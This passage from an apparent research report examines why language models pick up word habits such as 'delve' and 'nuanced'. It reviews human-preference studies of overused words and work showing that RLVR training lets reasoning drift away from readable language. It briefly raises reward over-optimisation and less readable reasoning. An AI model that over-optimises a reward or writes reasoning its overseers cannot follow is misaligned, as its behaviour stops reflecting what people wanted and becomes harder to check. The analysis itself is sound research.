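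Creature words in answers without Nerdy are better described as a side effect of a reward meant for another setting than as proxy over-optimisation. Nobody designed the Nerdy reward to measure what users without Nerdy wanted, so it was not a proxy for the quality of their answers. Over-optimisation remains possible within Nerdy. OpenAI could test for this by using the dose-response design described earlier and asking judges to rate Nerdy answers from successive checkpoints.

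### Outside studies of "delve"

Researchers had tried to trace an earlier habit to human feedback without access to a developer's records. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Between 2020 and 2024, the frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. They listed 50 words whose use had jumped without an obvious reason, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more often than people did when writing abstracts.

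To test whether human feedback was responsible, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was clearer when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because participants already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a different method. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and finished Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the words in their continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million words in the base model to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They then created 30 pairs of abstracts, each pair on the same topic, with many of the words Instruct favoured in one abstract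 and few in the other.

They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding those who rushed or failed attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstracts with more of the words. This result is highly significant in a simple test, but that test assumes every rating is independent.

Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same pair. They report that its estimate of 52.4% differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could be due to chance.

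Even a preference this small could matter if it is real. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons implies a reward difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. With λ at 0.05, a fully optimised model would multiply the odds of such answers by nearly seven. But in pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Human preference for individual words therefore does not explain this case well.

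The comparison of the two Llama models has another weakness, because Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Juzek and Ward considered SFT an unlikely source of overused words. The creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data make that assumption harder to defend.

### Habits that no reward favours

Even a known reward does not explain every new habit. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas and compared the changes in its style with the features its reward favoured. Half of the style features they could replicate were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. But bullet points became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

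Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also produce strange language without rewarding it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the reasoning that models write before their final answer. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct does not keep this reasoning close to ordinary language. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RLVR therefore sets no upper limit on how far the language can drift, while supervised fine-tuning does.

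To test this, they trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, each five times with RLVR and five times with SFT. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed parts of it to other models, which had to guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the RLVR models was harder to follow. For Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems.

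The Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were also worse at following each other's reasoning than those trained with SFT, even though only the random seed differed between runs. These results concern reasoning in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they may not apply to word habits in a chatbot's answers. If they do, a new version could pick up an odd phrase through chance differences in its training run, and an audit would find no reward that favoured the phrase.
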